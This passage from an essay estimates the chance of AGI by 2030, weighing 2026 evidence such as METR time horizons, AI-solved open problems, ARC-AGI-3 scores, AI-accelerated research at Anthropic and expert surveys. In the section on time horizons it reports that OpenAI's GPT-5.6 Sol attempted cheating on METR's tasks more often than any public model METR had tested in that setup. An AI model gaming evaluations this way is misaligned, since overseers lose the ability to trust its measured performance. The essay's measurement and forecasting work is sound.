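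Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormously long search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes. Computers don't contain such ideas by default, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. He therefore considers the timing very uncertain and thinks the probability of AGI's arrival should be spread over a long period. He also doubts that automation would help much, because most researchers never have an idea of this kind and the lucky ones have one in a lifetime.

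He attributes the success of language models to the vast human knowledge they have absorbed from their training data. But people mostly write down finished ideas and leave out the failed attempts that led to them, so a model trained on such writing might learn the results without learning how to make discoveries.

Demski accepted that the models of 2025 did poorly on truly new problems and needed far more data than people do. He expected developers to find ways around these limits, as they had with earlier ones. For example, a model that only imitates human writing can't do much better than that writing. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which lets a model improve as long as people can recognise a better answer. In 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which can take a model beyond human ability.

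An audience member at an earlier live debate compared this to whack-a-mole, a game in which a new mole pops up whenever a player hits one. Each time someone names a shortcoming, Demski suggests a fix, so he should expect more shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can fail any number of times, because they can always try again. They can also leave many shortcomings unfixed if AI becomes good enough at AI research to help with the rest. Benson-Tilsen objected that if the fixes never make AI creative, it won't be able to do the creative science that the remaining problems need.

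Demski's answer is a good reason to expect progress to continue, but unlimited attempts don't guarantee success by a particular date. He acknowledged this, noting that major changes in training had come about every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI would have to speed up the research. He also put the chance of superintelligence by July 2030 at no more than 10% if the only change by then were a 568-fold increase in training compute. By the end of the debate he had moved from about 50% to about 30%.

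Benson-Tilsen makes one of the most determined cases that AGI needs ideas researchers don't yet have. He put the probability that the work AI companies were doing in 2025 would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%, but he also said it was "obviously" above 0.1%.

Some of what both men believed in 2025 about novel work is now out of date. Demski had found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually wrote something plausible with a basic error, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. Models have since become much better at this. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after news that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, its author decided that the prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was a little more ambiguous.

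Benson-Tilsen's own predictions have held up better. He thought that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or match 2025 models with 300 times less training data. The prediction about science now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, because an AI can prove an old conjecture without inventing ideas that other mathematicians will use. The prediction about training data still seems to hold.

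He could also reply that when a machine does something impressive, this is partly evidence that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. That reply is reasonable for any single task, and it was true of chess, but it becomes less convincing as the list of such tasks grows to include most of what mathematicians do.

### How fast could a new approach mature?

If language models can't become AGI, some other approach would have to produce it. In a 2025 exchange with Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, Bouchard argued that nobody knows what that approach is. Bouchard thought that even if someone discovered it soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to working AGI within seven years.

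Byrnes also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he considered Bouchard's claim far too confident. He strongly disagreed if Bouchard meant a chance below 0.1%, but wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "below 20%". He pointed out that language models themselves had gone from obscurity in 2018 to their abilities in 2025.

Bouchard offered slower examples. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, dates from 1970, about four decades before AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made them popular. The researcher Yann LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that reaching that goal would take at least another decade, "and probably much more". Richard Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though understanding it may not mean being able to build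 it.

These examples measure the time from an idea's first publication. Byrnes agreed that this time is usually much longer than seven years. But he argued that the right idea may already be ten or more years old, and that some little-known group may be working on it with programs that don't yet do anything impressive. Backpropagation was in that position for decades. By the time a new approach attracts general attention, most of the work may be finished, and he guessed that AGI might then be no more than two years away.

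Bouchard replied that the chance that someone has already had the right idea is "basically unknowable". This is probably true, but it makes a very low probability of AGI this decade harder to defend. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the right approach already exists and has been developing for years, and a 3% chance that such an approach would reach AGI by the end of 2030. Her probability of AGI from this route alone is 0.6%, even if she is certain that language models will fail. To get it below 0.1% without changing the 3%, she would have to be about 97% sure that no such approach exists, which is hard to justify if the chance is unknowable.

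## How far should the abilities of current AI systems move the estimate?

Davidson's imaginary forecaster has been isolated since 1956 and knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Suppose she comes out of isolation in December 2026 and finds AI proving famous theorems and writing most of the code at a company that builds it. She will be astonished, but how far she should raise her probability depends on how much more likely each discovery is if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 than if it doesn't.

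AGI could fail to arrive this decade because progress stalls, or because it arrives slightly later, such as in 2033. If AGI is coming in 2033, the AI of 2026 would probably look much as it would if AGI were coming in 2030. The abilities of current systems can therefore be very strong evidence against AGI being a century away but still rather weak evidence for AGI this decade.

### Longer software tasks

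METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of AI progress, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and records how long they take. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

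P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI should succeed half the time. If β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

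In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

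Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in the middle of 2028. METR (2026) found a slower doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which would move the date to near the end of 2029. Even on the slower trend, AI would have a 50% chance of completing year-long software tasks before the decade ends.

The time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) could not settle on one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's rate of attempted cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

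The human times are uncertain too, since METR has to estimate some of them instead of timing anyone. METR (2026) thinks correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise those horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which outsiders can't check.

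A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this doesn't explain the past year's growth.

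According to Cotra, the trend up to 2025 pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A work week is about one doubling longer. Many people who expect AGI well after 2030 also expected horizons to keep growing, so this is moderate evidence at most.

### Famous problems and unfamiliar games

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional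 Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

If each of 50 famous open problems had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, the rate AI Impacts found, the chance of four or more solutions in one year would be about 1 in 4,000. Four solutions in a year would therefore show that mathematics has changed, but 4,000 is not the likelihood ratio for AGI. That ratio depends on how likely AI was to become this good at mathematics even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, and that probability was far higher than 1 in 4,000. Someone who expected AI to master whatever a computer can check, including proofs, and to get stuck on the rest would have predicted these results.

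François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to pose problems that nobody has trained an AI to solve. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

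A rise this fast is hard to explain if AI only repeats what it has absorbed. It is easier to explain if developers can overcome almost any weakness once somebody has built a good test for it, since the test gives every company a target. However, both explanations are about tests with definite answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

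### AI that helps to build AI

If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, progress could become much faster than past trends suggest. Many forecasts of AGI this decade depend on this happening, so signs of it should move the estimate more than another high test score.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because writing more code doesn't produce better ideas. Kwa (2026), of METR, still inferred from an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that the company's researchers had become more than twice as productive. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others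 at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR has since made a much more thorough attempt. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

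The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public figure is growth in an index of test scores, which METR put at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. Describing this growth as "twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. If later points are easier to gain, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

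Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's own index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant ordinary help from AI tools, or the situation may have changed. DeepMind's measurements deserve more weight than his interview, but the interview makes them weaker evidence against acceleration.

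Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the old pace, plausibly because of AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. Both extrapolations extend a short, very steep curve, and the parts of research not yet automated may well be the hardest to automate.

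A more cautious assumption is that progress stays at twice the old pace. The four years to the end of 2030 would still contain eight years of progress at the old pace, so someone who had expected AGI at the end of 2034 would now expect it by the end of 2030. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would expect it in the autumn of 2032. Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a substantial probability to fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A speed-up large enough to surprise even him must have been fairly unlikely if AGI is far away.

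### Work that a computer can't mark

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models also do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

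In its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though that bar is presumably lower than being useful.

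METR's main tasks are far tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite result, and the professionals who do them know as little about the project as a new employee would. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

The unevenness matters because the strict definition depends on the fields where AI is weakest. METR expects time horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some kind of judgement-heavy work is a thousandth of its 40 hours in software, or about two and a half minutes, it would need between 15 and 16 doublings to reach a working year. That would take until the middle of 2031 at one doubling every 3.6 months, and until 2035 at one every 196 days. So AGI could arrive after the deadline even if no trend slows down.

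Performance on physical tasks is weaker evidence. In a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid robot and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That would be a poor score for a skilled person, but the strict definition excludes physical work, so the result provides little evidence about when an AI will match the best lawyers and scientists.

Any system four years short of AGI must still fail at something, and failure at whole jobs is roughly what one would expect. These failures would lower the estimate much more if AI had stopped improving at such work, but METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that it hasn't.

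### Bouchard's case for less than 1 in 1,000

Most of this evidence is newer than the best-developed case for a tiny probability. Bouchard argued in 2025 that AGI before the end of 2032 was much less likely than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps less likely than 1 in 10,000:

1. General intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people.
2. More computing and data can't make up for this in time.
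3. High test scores don't show that AI is catching up, because tests that software can mark leave out most intellectual work.
4. Real work is a better measure, and AI has done little to raise productivity there.
5. So AGI needs a new approach, which would take longer than seven years to mature.

The first step has held up best. On ARC-AGI-3, AI systems have gone from failing to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in one sitting to doing it fairly well, which is quick learning in some sense. But nobody has shown that the same systems could spend a year in a job and become steadily better at it. Critics can reply that AI doesn't have to learn as efficiently as people if developers have enough data and computing power. That reply is stronger for mathematics than for psychotherapy, where most sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons.

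For the second step, Bouchard cited Toby Ord's calculation about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ord calculated that scaling it up by as much again as companies already had would take five times the world's yearly electricity production. That may be correct, but AI improved very quickly in the following year without such a scale-up. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic suggest that better methods accounted for much of this improvement. A limit on scaling would therefore prevent AGI only if there were no other way to make progress.

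Bouchard illustrated the third step with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve. In spring 2025, OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o had all scored zero, and the best model had scored below 5%. Critics replied that the designers had picked puzzles that were hard for AI, so low scores were weak evidence about its general ability. They added that scores on such tests often stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%. Bouchard had written that a high score would be incremental progress towards AGI, but that even a score of 100% could not show that a system was an AGI. Both statements are reasonable, and they commit Bouchard to counting this result as progress, but not as proof that AGI is near.

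The fourth step relied partly on a METR study in which programmers were 19% slower with an AI assistant. In another study, AI helped inexperienced customer support workers but slightly worsened some results for the best ones. Bouchard also mocked Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Amodei was wrong about the date, though Anthropic itself reached that share by September 2026. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace points the opposite way from its earlier study, at least for people who build AI. The effect on the wider economy is less clear. When one critic cited OpenAI's fast-growing revenue, Bouchard answered that the right measure was how much profit OpenAI's customers make from its models, and there is little good evidence on that.

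New results count most clearly against Bouchard's claim that AI had no correct and novel ideas and might not get one even with a million times more computing and data. Bouchard could reply, as Benson-Tilsen might, that mathematics needed less general intelligence than we thought. But this was not the prediction in 2025, and anyone who changes a theory to fit new results should trust it less.

Suppose a reader in 2025 gave a 2% chance that Bouchard was wrong about how AI generalises, and a 5% chance of AGI this decade in that case, so that the probability of AGI was 0.1%. Suppose also that the results of 2026 were ten times as likely if Bouchard was wrong as if Bouchard was right. The chance that Bouchard was wrong then rises to 17%, and the probability of AGI to 0.8%. If the reader also raises the 5% to 15% because of the results, the probability of AGI is 2.5%.

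### From the evidence to a probability

Here is one rough set of judgements about how likely each result was. Readers who disagree can put in their own figures.

| Evidence by December 2026 | Chance if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of about a work week | 90% | 40% | 2.3 |
| AI solves several famous open problems | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 rises from under 1% to 70% | 85% | 45% | 1.9 |
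| AI about doubles the pace at Anthropic | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| No model meets Epoch's employee standard | 75% | 95% | 0.8 |
| DeepMind measures no significant speed-up | 55% | 75% | 0.7 |

If these results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 20, but they clearly aren't. The four favourable results probably owe a lot to one cause, the great success of training on problems with checkable answers. Suppose this success was 90% likely if AGI arrives by 2030 and 25% likely if it doesn't, and that, given that success, the four results were equally likely either way. Their combined likelihood ratio is then 3.6 instead of 34, and including the two unfavourable results lowers it to about 2.

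The truth is probably somewhere between those extremes. The starting probability makes an enormous difference to where a forecaster ends up:

| Prior | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 111 |
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 11 |
| 2% | 4% | 29% | 5.4 |
| 8% | 15% | 63% | 1.3 |

Someone who starts at 1% or 2% could reasonably reach 10% on this evidence, but only by treating the results as fairly independent. Someone who starts at 0.1% could reach 10% only if the results were about 111 times as likely with AGI by 2030 as without it. Even if they were 90% likely with it, they could be no more than about 0.8% likely without it.

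The abilities of current AI systems aren't that strong as evidence for AGI by 2030. It is easy to imagine AI that excels at checkable problems but remains a poor employee for decades, and today's systems are already better at such problems than at ordinary jobs. If the chance of seeing AI like today's without AGI by 2030 were 5% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would be between 9 and 18, which would raise a prior of 0.1% to about 1% to 2%. An AI that ran a company well for a year, or did a scientist's whole job, would be stronger evidence because it would be much harder to explain if AGI were far away.

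### Evidence that the prior already includes

The 63% in the last row is too high, because someone who starts at 8% can't consistently use a ratio of 20. A person who gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in the next four years will probably give it around 10% for the five years after that, if it hasn't arrived by then. The evidence would be about as likely if AGI were coming in 2033 as if it were coming in 2030. So even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the evidence has at least about a tenth of the chance it would have if AGI did. The ratio therefore can't exceed 10, and this person's probability can't exceed 47%. The limit hardly affects someone who starts at 0.1%, who presumably gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the early 2030s either.

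The 8% is the average that Davidson's computing methods give for 2027 to 2030 if computing grows fourfold a year. A forecaster who trusts those methods has already counted that growth, and would expect it to produce roughly the longer time horizons and rising scores on reasoning tests. If she leaves out the first and third rows of the evidence table, the ratio drops from 20 to 4.6 and her probability from 63% to 29%.

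The date of a prior matters for the same reason. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's calendar-year figure of 1.1% may count AI's whole record, provided she includes the long periods when it disappointed people. Bouchard's figure was a judgement made in late 2025, when GPT-5 was already on sale, so someone who starts from it can update only on what has happened since and should not count GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours.

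## What do forecasters now expect, and how accurate have they been?

Like Bouchard's figure, any recent forecast of AGI is a posterior that already includes much of the evidence. A reader who has updated on METR's findings at Anthropic would count them twice by updating again because a forecaster did so too. Other people's forecasts are still a useful check on one's own. How much weight they deserve depends on the exact question the forecasters answered and how well those forecasters have predicted AI so far.

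### The large surveys

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, mostly political ones. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (dates from Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*), both groups estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical work. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that this will ever happen, and the experts' figure was similar. The institute reports that, if it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

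If the experts' first 25% of probability is spread evenly over the years to 2039, these dates imply roughly an 8.5% chance by the end of 2030. Allowing for the 20% chance that it never happens lowers this to about 7%. The experts' real figure is probably lower still, since most people give the next few years less than an even share.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered a much larger group, 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without disruption. 80,000 Hours estimates that this forecast reaches 25% in the early 2030s. Interpolating gives a chance of between 15% and 20% by the end of 2030, at least twice the panel's figure.

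But the researchers gave very different dates when asked about occupations. They gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

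80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. Another pair of answers supports the second explanation. The median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, even though the survey's estimate for AI beating people at everything by roughly the same date was about 25%. The survey can therefore be quoted for either a substantial or a low probability, depending on whether one uses the question about tasks or the one about occupations.

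The combined dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and a way to merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the new panel, originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. An expert who is sure that 23% will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, and the institute corrected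 the wording. The critic also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios described something close to AGI, which left no suitable option for people who expected less.

Forecasts made before ChatGPT were far lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, about 30 superforecasters gave a median chance of 1% that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030 that AGI existed. The experts who answered gave 3%.

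### The dates that moved in November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will meet the strict definition before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows its development. This latest forecast from the AI Futures Project is much earlier than its previous ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave January 2030 as Lifland's median for an easier milestone, AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers. He gave a 10% chance that even that would come after October 2070.

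In April, the group had also brought its forecasts forward, by about a year and a half for AGI. The AI Futures Project explained that the time horizons METR measured were growing faster than it had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His other change was mostly a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he decided that AI could replace the engineers once it reliably completed tasks that take a person one year, instead of three.

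The November change came mainly from METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, including employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these pointed to a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

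When a reported result is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Someone who trusted the model's 4% would then conclude that the speed-up was only 20% likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust their old model less than that. This is reasonable for a model with so many guessed inputs, but it is also a reason not to trust its replacement too much.

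Karthik Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the computing used for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He also doubts the employees' reports of speed-ups, which reached twelvefold in October. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its latest AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies people work only about 1.3 times as fast.

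His other objection matters more for the strict definition. METR's report is about automating AI research and contains no evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become an expert at everything else. Many people who forecast late dates for AGI doubt that it would. It may need data from hospitals, courts or factories that it can't get by reasoning in a data centre.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the move towards earlier dates is correct but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many people are now making changes they should have made months ago. Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nothing slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster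 Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had argued for a year and a half that poor learning on the job was holding AI back.

Scott Alexander's median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but it arrives in 2031 in the scenario he thinks most likely, described in Astral Codex Ten. He reasons that AI already seems intelligent enough for this work, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as confusion and poor awareness of its situation, are shrinking. He gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, so his forecast is not independent of theirs.

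### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-informed people who expect AGI to arrive late. He discussed his forecast with Kokotajlo in an interview published on 27 November as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that a rapid feedback loop will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

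Erdil's own words were slightly more cautious. He put the chance of what he called a software-only singularity in the next three years at "maybe" 10% to 20%. In this scenario, better AI uses a fixed stock of computing and data more efficiently, which produces still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, and ten years of progress might take six months. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that the loop would go that far. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for vast amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

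Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. If Erdil's odds are 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are just over 1 to 1, they differ by a factor of a little over four, or a little over nine if we take Erdil's lower figure. Kokotajlo's and Bouchard's odds differed by a factor of at least 1,700. Erdil's figure covers only one route to AGI, so his total for this decade should be at least as high. He sees a substantial chance of AGI this decade even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

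The next year will partly test both men's forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam.

Putting the forecasts on a single date makes the spread easier to see. Most figures in the last column are interpolated, and the forecasts are for different milestones.

| Who | When | Milestone | Chance by end of 2030 |
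|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Matches top experts, with no deliberate slowdown | Above 35% to 65% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Beats any expert, through a software feedback loop | At least 10% to 20% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 36% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | February 2026 | Passes four tests, including robotics | 31% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 7% or less |
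| AI Impacts, question about tasks | October 2023 | Beats people at every task | 15% to 20% |
| AI Impacts, question about occupations | October 2023 | Can do every occupation | Under 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% |

### Who was too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened over about 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

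| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
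| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He did better on time horizons, predicting six hours by the end of 2026, and may turn out to have been too optimistic about revenue. He gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated small early gains on tests, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

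Mathematics produced the largest errors. In an AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, conducted in December 2024 and released in 2026, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. Todd had given only 7% by the end of 2027.

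Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy will change slowly however fast AI improves. If the forecasters had seen the 2026 test scores in advance, they would probably have predicted more economic change than has happened.

Todd also took part in the debate he is assessing. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to examine. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress is somewhat too strong. In a separate survey about 2025, the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath was 40%, and Epoch AI puts the actual score at 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a computer security test, and AI reached 82%. According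 to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters were about right on test scores overall, too low on revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

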